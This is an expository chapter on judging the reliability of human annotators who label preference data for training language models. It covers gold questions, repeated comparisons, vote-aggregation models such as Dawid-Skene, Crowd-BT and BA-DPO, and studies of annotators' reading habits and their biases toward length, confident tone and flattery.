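A reward model's confidence can also reflect a bias in its training data. If the annotators it learned from liked long answers, it will tend to be most confident about comparisons in which the longer answer won. Ben, who always picks the longer answer without reading either, would do well on a test built from these comparisons. Experts might not notice the problem, because the longer answer in each comparison may really be better. The developer could guard against this by choosing gold questions in which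 the shorter answer is right about half the time.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which asked people to rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images, shows the weakness of an unbalanced test. Its five attention checks were all completely harmless, so anyone who clicked "Not at all harmful" on everything would pass. The researchers knew this and also looked for people who chose that rating unusually often, or who rushed through most items but occasionally paused for a long time.

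### An experiment with 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues tested their gold questions on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. They asked 90 people to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF and included a request for help smuggling weapons across a border.

Two of the nine comparisons were gold questions. Half of the participants saw them in their ordinary form, and the other half saw them with an added sentence that announced an attention check and told participants which answer to select. Surveys commonly use instructed checks like this to find people who aren't reading. All participants knew they would earn a bonus for passing the check.

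The researchers then compared how well people who passed and people who failed did on the other seven comparisons, using the dataset's recorded preferences as the answer key.

| Type of check | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

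With both types of check, people who passed did better than people who failed, and the gap was larger with real gold questions. The researchers concluded that real gold questions are better for identifying good annotators.

The experiment is too small to establish this, because the 4-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Each person answered only seven ordinary comparisons, so one mistake lowers a score by 14 points, and a 4-point difference is less than a third of a question per person. Even if half of the participants had passed each type of check, which would give the most precise estimates, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points. The 11-point gap is stronger evidence that people who fail gold questions tend to make more mistakes elsewhere.

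Two questions are also too few to judge an individual. Someone who guesses on half of all comparisons and answers the rest correctly will pass both 56% of the time, and someone who guesses on everything will pass both 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to a hundred gold questions in practice.

The instructed checks had a flaw that may have made them look worse at separating careful annotators from careless ones. In one check, the user wants to make an ex feel bad on social media. The added sentence told participants to select the second answer, which explains how to do it, while the general instructions told them to choose the safer answer. Someone who read everything and followed the general instructions would have failed the check but done well on the other comparisons, which would have narrowed the gap between those who passed and those who failed.

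The two types of check also measure different things. A real gold question in this experiment required the same judgement about safety as the other seven comparisons, while an instructed check required only careful reading. Someone who read carefully but had an unusual idea of what "safer" meant could pass the instructed checks and fail the gold questions, and would lose marks on the other comparisons for the same reason. Gold questions may therefore have predicted accuracy better partly because they measured judgement as well as attention. A developer might welcome this, but it means a failed gold question isn't proof of carelessness.

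### Careful but unskilled

The ordinary comparisons in the experiment were also easy, because the researchers used only those for which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%. The results therefore don't show whether people who pass gold questions are better at difficult comparisons.

There is good reason to doubt that clear gold questions can distinguish more skilled annotators from less skilled ones when both are careful. Suppose two annotators always pay attention and get 97% of clear comparisons right, but one gets 80% of difficult ones right and the other 60%. No number of clear gold questions will distinguish them. Chloe, who read both answers to the oven question carefully but misremembered the conversion formula, would pass any test that didn't require knowledge she lacked.

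DeepMind's screening for GopherCite fits this pattern. Far more people passed its check of obvious examples than passed the first round of its main test, though sharing the researchers' taste also helped people pass the main test.

In a hate-speech study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), eight candidates labelled German TikTok comments. One passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the others about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The average kappa between this person and each of the others was 0.13, not much better than chance. The researchers excluded the candidate, although low agreement cannot show whether the person had misunderstood the task or just read the comments differently. They also excluded someone who got two of the three attention checks right, because the pass mark was 80% and a single mistake was therefore enough to fail.

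Clear questions may also overstate how careful someone is. *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that η is the same for every comparison, but people may well put in less effort when a comparison takes more work. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, asked online workers to draw boxes around the faces in photographs. Their accuracy dropped markedly as the number of faces increased, up to a maximum of 14. Drawing boxes is quite different from comparing answers, but long answers likewise take more work to read than short ones. If half of an annotator's ordinary comparisons are long, and she reads all of the short ones but only half of the long ones, her η is 0.75. A test made of short gold questions will put it at 1.

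Large annotation projects often combine several checks, which covers some of these gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset gathered in several countries, with annotators organised into groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could start the main work only after its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests in training. During the main work, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in their own words. The project removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting annotation, describes a project that labelled tweets in batches of 40. Each batch contained one instructed check, two repeated tweets and two tweets whose offensiveness should have been obvious. The researchers discarded any batch with two or more failures on these checks, which removed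 12% of their data. These figures don't show how many careless annotators passed the checks or how many careful ones failed them.

### When annotators recognise the test

Gold questions separate careful annotators from careless ones only if annotators can't tell which questions they are. An annotator who recognizes them can read those carefully, guess on everything else, and still get an excellent score, even though her data is nearly useless.

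Reusing the same gold questions makes them easier to recognise. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers flagged gold questions that came up repeatedly from a small pool. Annotators can also identify gold questions by comparing what they were shown. If the developer has 50 gold questions and shows each annotator 30 of them, two annotators will have about 18 in common. When every ordinary comparison goes to only one person, any question both have seen must be a gold question.

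A large pool would prevent this, but a busy annotator gets through questions quickly. Hettiachchi and colleagues report a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of items a worker labels. It comes from research on estimating quantities such as prices, so it may not suit preferences. For 1,000 comparisons a week, it gives about 32 gold questions, so a pool of 100 would run out in just over three weeks. A six-week data contract would need a pool of about 200.

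Another problem is that Liu and colleagues' method selects unusual comparisons, because it picks those for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. The two gold questions in the Prolific experiment had estimated probabilities above 99.99%. A comparison between an answer that openly helps someone commit a crime and one that refuses would stand out among comparisons like the two histories of the bed, even in exactly the same format. The more certain the answer to a gold question is, the less the question tends to resemble ordinary work. The experiment could not reveal this problem because its other seven comparisons were also clear, and each person saw only nine in total.

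A developer could reduce the conflict by making gold questions whose answers are certain but not obvious. Oleson and colleagues, whose 2011 research both papers cite, proposed generating new gold questions by altering data that people had already labelled. For preferences, this could mean taking two ordinary answers and adding a factual error to one, as in the altered oven question, where the long and friendly answer recommends 200 °C. That question looks like any other comparison, but Ben and Chloe would both get it wrong. Selecting gold questions by the reward model's certainty might miss it, because a model that scores long answers highly could be uncertain or confidently wrong about it. Questions like this would test whether annotators check facts, but they would not help with comparisons such as the original oven question, which contains no error.

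## What can be learned about an annotator without an answer key?

The original oven question would make a poor gold question, because people may reasonably prefer either answer. A developer can still use it to learn about annotators by showing it to the same person twice, or by showing it to several people and comparing their choices. Both checks depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes, which can be wrong without any sign in the data.

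### Showing the same comparison twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes putting some comparisons into an annotator's work a second time and counting how often she repeats her choice. If she guesses, she repeats it half the time. If she judges with care, she may still change her mind, with probability δ/2. Here δ measures instability: it is 0 for someone who never wavers and 1 for someone whose second choice has nothing to do with her first. Since she judges a share η of comparisons with care and guesses on the rest,

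P(same choice) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.2, an annotator who is always careful repeats 90% of her choices, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons repeats 82%. At the error rates used earlier for expert checks, distinguishing them takes about 120 repeated comparisons, whereas the expert check needed about 850 questions when c̄ was 0.4. For someone who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, 120 more is 12% more work.

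The formula has the same form as the one for agreement with an expert, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. A repeated question is therefore more informative than one compared with an expert's answer whenever 1 − δ is greater than c̄, which happens when a careful annotator agrees with her earlier self more often than with the expert.

Whether an annotator agrees with herself more often than with an expert on close calls depends on why careful people split on them. Suppose one response gives a number, the other gives a formula, and careful people favor the number 60 to 40. If 60% of them always choose the number and 40% always choose the formula, each will repeat her choice every time, but an expert will agree with her only about half the time. If instead each person chooses the number with 60% probability on every occasion, she will repeat her choice only 52% of the time, and an expert who wavers in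 the same way will match her equally often. Repeating the comparison would then be cheaper than asking an expert but no more informative.

*How Humans Help LLMs* tends to treat annotators' tastes as stable. It argues that a committed annotator should be consistent over time, and it uses a single δ for every comparison. In its calculations, repeats do better than the best possible expert check over a wide range of test lengths, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most comparisons are close. But if those comparisons are close because annotators waver, δ will be largest on the dataset where repeats look most useful.

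### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured on a small scale how stable such choices are. Participants on Prolific compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. One answer drew on personal details about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

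| First choice | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If these people were fully careful both times, 1 − δ/2 is 0.68, so δ is 0.64 and 1 − δ is 0.36, slightly below the c̄ of 0.4 in the expert example. Telling a fully careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons would then take more than 1,000 repeats instead of 120, and repeats would no longer have an advantage over an expert.

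Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way, so δ could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.85. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance.

The scale probably made people look less stable than a forced choice would have. It included "about the same", so a move from a slight preference to a tie presumably counted as a change. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If 18% of the repeats were also ties, and half of those people would have kept their first choice when forced to pick, the rate would have been about 77% and δ about 0.46.

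The task was also unusually personal, since participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. Paid annotators usually follow instructions, which may make their judgements more consistent. Still, the result is not far from the 74.2% that Abercrombie and colleagues found for labels on short texts. A δ of 0.2 looks optimistic unless the developer picks fairly clear comparisons to repeat.

### What a repeat rate leaves open

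A repeat rate of 68% could come from careful participants, but it would also fit people with a δ of 0.2 who guessed on 55% of the comparisons, or people who never waver but guessed on 64%. The formula contains only the product η(1 − δ), so no number of repeats can separate carelessness from instability. To estimate η, a developer needs a separate estimate of δ, for example from a group it has observed working carefully on the same comparisons. Without one, it can at most rank its annotators, and only if careful people are all about equally steady.

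The formula may slightly understate how easy carelessness is to detect, because it assumes that an annotator is either careful both times or guesses both times. If her attention varies independently between the two occasions, she is careful on both only η² of the time. An annotator with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 would then make the same choice about 76% of the time, and about 45 repeated items would be enough to distinguish her from a fully careful annotator.

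A more serious problem is that an annotator can be consistently biased. Ben, who habitually picks the longer answer, repeats every choice and gets a perfect score. So does someone who always picks the answer on the left. The developer can catch the left-side habit by swapping the two answers the second time, but this doesn't expose Ben's. An annotator can also repeat her choice from memory, so the second showing should come well after the first.

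### Working out the answers from the votes

Other annotators can provide an outside check on an annotator's judgments, which repeats cannot. True answers are often difficult and expensive to get, so researchers commonly have several people judge each item and each person judge several items (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017). The overlap lets them estimate the right answers and everyone's accuracy together.

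The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a standard way to do this in 1979. Suppose Ana and two new annotators, Emil and Faye, judge the same 100 comparisons. Each comparison has one right answer, which the developer doesn't know. All three agree on 45. Emil is the odd one out on 21, Faye on another 21, and Ana on 13.

1. The developer starts by assuming that the majority is always right.
2. It then scores the annotators against these provisional answers. Ana is in the majority 87 times and the other two 79 times each, so their estimated accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
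3. Next it reconsiders the answers, giving more weight to accurate people. A vote from someone with accuracy a multiplies the odds of an answer by a/(1 − a), which is 6.7 for Ana and 3.8 for each of the others. Where Emil and Faye outvote Ana, the odds in their favour are 3.8 × 3.8 / 6.7, or about 2.1 to 1, so there is a 68% chance that they are right.
4. It scores everyone again using these probabilities. On each comparison where Ana stood alone, Emil and Faye now earn 0.68 of a point and Ana earns 0.32. The estimates become 85%, 74% and 74%.
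5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimates settle at 90% for Ana and 70% for the other two. On each of the 13 comparisons where Ana disagreed with both of them, there is now a 62% chance that she was right.

The evidence for this is how often each pair of annotators agrees. Ana agrees with Emil on 66 comparisons and with Faye on 66, but Emil and Faye agree on only 58. If annotators make mistakes independently, the one the others agree with most is the most accurate.

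The votes on these 100 comparisons would be equally likely if the correct answer to every comparison were reversed, with Ana right 10% of the time and the others 30%. The votes alone can't rule this out, so the developer has to assume that most annotators are better than chance or check a few answers.

### Adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model

In the example, every comparison was equally difficult. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, dropped this assumption by giving each annotator an accuracy, a, inside the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that answer 1 wins, then in their model, Crowd-BT,

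P(annotator chooses answer 1) = aP + (1 − a)(1 − P)

An annotator with a = 1 chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which includes sometimes picking the weaker answer when the two are close. An annotator with a = ½ chooses at random, and one with a = 0 systematically favors the worse answer. When the two answers are equally good, P is ½ and annotators split evenly whatever their a, so disagreeing with others on a close call has little effect on an annotator's estimated a.

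Crowd-BT is closely related to the commitment model, in which an annotator chooses answer 1 with probability ηP + (1 − η)/2. This is the Crowd-BT formula with

a = (1 + η)/2

so someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons has η = 0.8 and a = 0.9, because half of her guesses turn out right. Crowd-BT also allows accuracies below ½, which would need a negative η.

The method can work even if two annotators never judge the same comparison. If one compares text A with text B and another compares B with C, B's score connects their choices. RLHF has fewer of these links because an answer often appears in only a few comparisons. A reward model can supply some of the missing links by learning what good answers have in common.

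Chen and colleagues first tested Crowd-BT on simulated annotators, who made 4,000 comparisons among 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method put in the right order.

| Average accuracy of annotators | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT started from five gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

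Estimating annotators' accuracy helped when most of them were better than chance, and it helped more when their average accuracy was lower. When most annotators tended to pick the worse option, Crowd-BT produced a nearly reversed ranking. Starting the calculation from each annotator's score on just five gold questions fixed this.

Crowd-BT's gain on real data was small. The researchers asked 624 people which of two passages was harder to read, and compared the results with the passages' known reading levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry at the same settings. There was little for Crowd-BT to correct because the annotators were already good, and it estimated that about half were perfect.

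Chen and colleagues also suggest making gold questions without an expert by using comparisons that more than ten annotators have judged and on which at least 90% agree. This gives a developer more gold questions, but if most annotators favour longer answers, the answer key will have the same bias.

### Careless or less discerning?

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate reliability in a slightly different way. Their model multiplies the difference in reward by the annotator's reliability, β, which runs from −1 for someone who reverses every preference to 1 for an ideal annotator:

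P(annotator chooses answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

A low η looks like inattention, while a low β looks like poor discernment, since the annotator notices large differences and misses small ones. An annotator who guesses on half of all comparisons (η = 0.5) and one with β = 0.5 both pick the better answer about 62% of the time when the difference in reward is 1. When the difference is 4, the first picks it only 74% of the time, because she still guesses on half of the comparisons, but the second picks it 88% of the time. Telling them apart therefore takes comparisons of varied difficulty.

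The scale of β is arbitrary. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only their product, as with η and 1 − δ. Shejole and colleagues set the scale by fixing the spread of the rewards. The resulting values rank annotators by reliability, but they don't provide a natural pass mark.

The researchers tested their method on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. The dataset's creators had already used gold questions to remove poor workers, which may explain the small gain. The researchers then added simulated workers who chose at random, always picked the same side or reversed the right answer. As the share of these workers rose to 44%, methods that estimated reliability lost much less accuracy than those that treated all workers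 alike.

Estimating reliability this way is therefore most useful when the pool of annotators may be bad, and it adds little once a developer has screened its annotators well. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes a Bayesian version that estimates item quality and rater reliability together.

### Annotators who choose the wrong way round

An annotator who always chooses the worse answer is as informative as one who always chooses the better one, provided the developer knows to reverse her choices. For example, in some of Anthropic's conversations, annotators had to choose the more harmful reply. Someone who misread the instructions and always chose the less harmful one would have produced labels that could be reversed and used.

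In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) present a method that trains a reward model and learns a trust value for each annotator at the same time. The method keeps an annotator's choices as they are if the value is positive, gives them little weight if it is near zero and reverses them if it is negative. Because all the annotators' choices train the same reward model, no two annotators need to judge the same comparison.

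The annotators in these experiments were simulated, and most of the policy-learning tests used virtual robots. In one task, three annotators were reliable and one reversed every preference. A robot trained with the method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. A robot trained with a standard method that treated all annotators as equally reliable made little progress.

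The researchers also examined when the method learns the right reward and when it learns the opposite. It got the direction right in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, but wrong in all 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three reversed.

Even when most annotators were reliable, the result depended on the reward model's starting scores. The successful runs began with a reward model that scored everything equally, so each annotator had the same influence on its first step. When the researchers began with large random scores instead, the method got the direction right in only 36% of runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, because it initially gave more weight to whichever annotators happened to agree with those scores.

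Researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. Hosseini and colleagues cite two methods, RE-PO and RGPO, that estimate how reliable annotators are and weight their choices accordingly in training.

### Do annotators make independent mistakes?

Dawid and Skene's method treats each vote as separate evidence, which is only justified if annotators make their mistakes independently. Majority voting offers a rough test. If three people are each right 72% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right

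0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%

of the time. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on comparisons that several of their annotators had judged. Individual annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. Combining votes clearly helped, but it delivered only about half of the expected gain.

Shared mistakes would explain the shortfall. For instance, if all three annotators prefer summaries that copy sentences from the post, the second and third votes can't correct the first on comparisons where that preference leads to the wrong choice.

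Differences in difficulty between comparisons would also explain it. If annotators match the researchers 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 54% on the other half, they average 72%. A majority of three then reaches 97% on the easy half and 56% on the hard half, which averages 77%. The extra votes add little accuracy on the hard half, even though the annotators share no bad habit.

A third explanation is that the researchers were sometimes wrong. They agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If each comparison had a right answer and everyone's mistakes were independent, that rate would mean each researcher was right about 84% of the time. Annotators who matched them 72% of the time would be right about 82% of the time, and the majority vote of three such annotators would be right about 92% of the time. But that vote would match a researcher only 78% of the time, very close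 to what Stiennon and colleagues observed.

The result therefore can't show whether the annotators' mistakes were independent. A better reference would help, such as the researchers' judgments after discussing comparisons with each other. Their agreement rose to about 95% when they did this, though some of the increase may have come from one person persuading another. Questions of fact would provide a cleaner test, because the right answer doesn't depend on taste.

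Some comparisons also have no right answer. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven annotators compared two summaries of a post by an anxious bride-to-be. Four chose the summary that slightly misstated her worries, and three chose the one that was accurate but missed the main point. A method that treated the majority's choice as correct would mark down the other three for giving more weight to accuracy.

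### When the majority is wrong

These methods can underrate the best annotators when others share a habit. Suppose three people work like Ben and always choose the longer answer, which is right half the time. Ana is right 90% of the time on the same comparisons. Because the three always agree, the calculation estimates their accuracy at 100%. Ana agrees with them only half the time, so her estimated accuracy is no better than chance and her choices get no weight.

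The people with the shared habit can be a minority. With two annotators like Ben and three careful ones who are each right 90% of the time, the explanation that best fits the votes is still that the two are perfect and the other three are guessing. Two people who never disagree form a stronger pattern than three who make occasional independent mistakes. A calculation that starts from the majority vote may still settle on the true explanation, but only because of where it started.

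Gold questions can provide a better starting point, as they did in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. Each simulated annotator was equally likely to make a mistake on every comparison, so any gold question could help expose the bad annotators. Ben, however, is wrong only on comparisons where the shorter answer is better, so a test meant to catch him must include some of those.

A specialist can be outvoted in the same way. In the altered oven question, four people might like the long, friendly answer while Ana alone notices that 200 °C is wrong. The method treats the four votes as independent evidence, even though all four people missed the same error. If it estimates each of the four to be 90% accurate, their votes together give odds of 6,561 to 1 in favor of the long answer. Even if it estimates Ana to be 99% accurate, the odds against her are about 66 to 1.

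A single accuracy score per person makes this worse because it doesn't show which subjects someone knows better than her colleagues. A chemist might be average at judging poems but nearly always right about solvents. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their single trust value per annotator can't capture such differences and leave the problem to future work.

Developers who remove annotators solely for low agreement run a similar risk. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common filters on subjective tasks and found that the filters often removed annotators who disagreed with others rather than spammers.

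Repeated questions can help a developer avoid that mistake. An annotator who often disagrees with her colleagues but makes the same choices when shown the same comparisons again is probably not guessing. She could be a specialist, someone with unusual tastes or another Ben, and the quickest way to find out is to ask her to explain a few of her choices.

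## What do strong annotators do differently?

A developer can use gold questions, repeated comparisons and other annotators' choices to decide which annotators to trust. These checks don't show what those annotators do while they work, which the developer would need to know to hire people with good habits or teach those habits to others.

Researchers have measured how a few habits relate to annotators' choices. For others the evidence is only suggestive, because researchers measured something related, such as a bias in a whole group. For the rest, we have only the assertions of people who work with annotators. An annotation company's list of the qualities of a great annotator is only a claim unless the company shows that people with those qualities make better choices than others on the same comparisons.

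### Reading and re-reading

Researchers have measured how annotators read more directly than any of their other habits. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people on Prolific to choose the more helpful of two answers from Anthropic's data. The software blurred the text, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal a small part at a time, so the researchers could record which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long. Each person judged ten of the 1,000 comparisons, and three people judged each one.

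Participants went back to the prompt or to an answer in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. The researchers also compared how participants read when they agreed with each other and when they disagreed.

| Reading behaviour | When annotators agreed | When they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to something already read | More common | Less common |
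| Going back and forth between the answers | Less common | More common |
| Average moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Average reading time per word | 315 milliseconds | 338 milliseconds |
| Share of words uncovered | 58% | 57% |

The first and third rows seem to conflict, because anyone who returns to something makes an extra move. They are consistent if agreement is associated with a single look back, which may confirm a choice, and disagreement with repeated switching, which suggests that the annotator can't decide.

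Re-reading is only weakly linked to agreement. If the statistical test covered about 3,000 observations, agreeing and disagreeing annotators differed by roughly 6 percentage points in how often they re-read. The study also doesn't show that re-reading improves choices, because hard comparisons could make people read slowly, switch between answers and disagree, however careful they are. Most participants re-read in some of their ten trials and not in others, so the results don't point to a more reliable group of habitual re-readers.

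Participants often stopped before the end of an answer. On average they skipped 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. The amount of text they uncovered had no clear relation to agreement, but annotators who skim can agree and still miss an error. If the 200 °C in the altered oven answer appeared only in the last sentence, three people who stopped early could all miss it and choose that answer. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking annotators comprehension questions about the later parts of answers.

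### Time per comparison

Annotators' time is easier to record than their reading, but it mostly reflects how much they have to read. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), people judging web pages took more than 20 seconds on average to read each one, and reading took up most of their time. To compare annotators' speed, a developer should therefore give everyone the same comparisons, or at least divide each person's time by the number of words.

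Even then, taking longer isn't a sign of better work. The participants in the reading study who disagreed had read about 7% more slowly, probably because their comparisons were harder. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators assessed outputs that researchers had deliberately varied in quality. Choosing between two outputs took a median of 1.92 minutes and recovered the intended quality better than scoring them against a list of criteria, which took 4.73 minutes. The advantage was similar for more and less experienced annotators, and for those who took more or less time. This result compares two methods rather than fast and slow annotators, but it gives no sign that comparisons work only for annotators who spend longer on them.

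Extreme annotation times are more informative. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes a project in which people scored answers instead of comparing them. Large disagreements often came from annotators who had very quickly given several answers the same score, or who had taken more than 1,000 seconds. The researchers suspected negligence or lost concentration. On average, though, the hired annotators took 150 seconds and the researchers took 146.

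A minimum time per comparison can catch annotators who don't read at all. The average comparison in the reading study contained 356 words, so someone who chose within five seconds would have to read more than 4,000 words a minute. The evidence doesn't support ranking annotators by speed above that minimum.

### Knowing when to be confident

A strong annotator might also be good at telling which of her choices are doubtful. People use confidence scales differently, so Stiennon and colleagues calculated a separate threshold for each annotator on their nine-point scale. They expected an annotator's choices above her threshold to match their own 80% of the time on average.

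Suppose Gita and Hal each judge 100 comparisons that the researchers have also judged. They rate each comparison on a nine-point scale whose midpoint means no preference.

| Steps from the middle | Gita's choices | Matching the researchers | Hal's choices | Matching the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 2 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| 3 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 40 | 27 (68%) |
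| 4 | 5 | 5 (100%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |

Gita's threshold is two steps from the middle. Her 60 choices at or above it match the researchers' choices 85% of the time, and adding her one-step choices would lower that to 75%. Hal's threshold is four steps, because including his three-step choices would lower his match rate to 79%. A three-step mark is therefore strong evidence from Gita but fairly weak evidence from Hal.

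Gita and Hal both match the researchers on 75 of 100 comparisons, so a low threshold doesn't make Gita the better judge. The thresholds differ because Hal uses the top of the scale more often. Thresholds make their ratings comparable, but setting them takes many shared comparisons. With only 40 choices above the threshold, an 80% agreement rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

OpenAI used the thresholds to choose which comparisons to test its reward models on. For training, the researchers found low-confidence choices less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including. Annotators' confidence was therefore informative. The small retest on Prolific also supports this, since people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. Neither result shows that more accurate annotators are better at knowing when they might be wrong.

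### Seeing past a confident tone

Annotators who like answers for their style can mislead a reward model even if they read every word. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this on language models that are now long out of date. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of answers, and another marked specific errors. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

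Inattention can't easily explain this. When the researchers mixed in answers to a different prompt, participants rated them below the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But participants also marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their narrower judgements.

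In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

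Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Some of that correlation may reflect real quality, since good answers may sound more assured. The error counts are better evidence of bias, although the researchers who supplied the reference knew what they were looking for. The study measures the weakness across a group of attentive people, so it doesn't show whether some resisted the tone better than others or, if they did, whether that was because they knew more or checked more facts.

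### Resisting length and formatting

A preference for long answers is easier to study because a computer can count words. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people from a pool of 227 crowd workers and experts. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) examined the MultiPref judgements in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won 73% of them. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, beat answers without it at about the same rate.

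Some of these wins are deserved, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted direct preference optimization, tries to separate quality from habit by adding a bias, θ, for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(annotator chooses answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂ + θ(d₁ − d₂))))

For length, d is 1 if an answer is much longer than the other and 0 otherwise. If the rewards are equal, an annotator with θ = 0 picks the longer answer half the time, one with θ = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with θ = −1 picks it 27% of the time. Ben always picks the longer answer, so his estimated θ would grow without limit.

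The method estimates the biases while it trains the language model. When two answers are of similar length, the bias term θ drops out of the formula, so those comparisons give information only about quality. When the lengths differ, an annotator's choices also show how much she favours longer answers. In the researchers' two main models, the average bias settled between about 0.7 and 0.8. It would have been 0.99 if every win by a longer answer had counted as bias.

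But a developer can't tell from the choices alone how much of the average is bias. Suppose the method gives Ana a θ of 0.2 and Chloe a θ of 1.2. If the reward of every longer answer rose by 0.2 and both biases fell by 0.2, every probability would stay the same, but Ana would look unbiased. The data determine only the difference between the two biases. The developer has to decide how much length should add to the reward, or find annotators already known to be unbiased.

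Ferrara and colleagues do not report how much individual biases varied among the 227 real annotators. They checked their estimates of individual bias only on 60 simulated annotators, which they had programmed to favour answers signed with certain kinds of names. For the two biases they planted, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.95 and 0.98.

Real annotators would be harder to measure. Each simulated annotator supplied more than 400 judgements for training, while the people in MultiPref averaged about 136, about 80 of them between answers of very different lengths. With 80 judgements and a 73% win rate, the standard error of one person's θ is about 0.25, before allowing for differences in quality between the answers. The method might pick out someone like Ben, but it could not rank the others precisely.

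The missing spread matters because different groups could produce the same 73%. Everyone might mildly favor longer answers, or 46% of annotators might always choose the longer answer while the other 54% ignored length. A developer could remove the bias by hiring differently only in the second case, because in the first everyone in the pool would share it.

Regardless of how much the bias varied, its average affected the trained model. Training the smaller model on these judgements with ordinary DPO made its answers about a third longer, and BA-DPO removed roughly half of that increase.

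### Resisting flattery

Annotators might also reward answers that tell users what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, an open platform where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

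Much of this preference for agreeable answers is harmless, because users are often right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims about moral or personal matters are a better test, because a good answer should push back on them. For these claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment.

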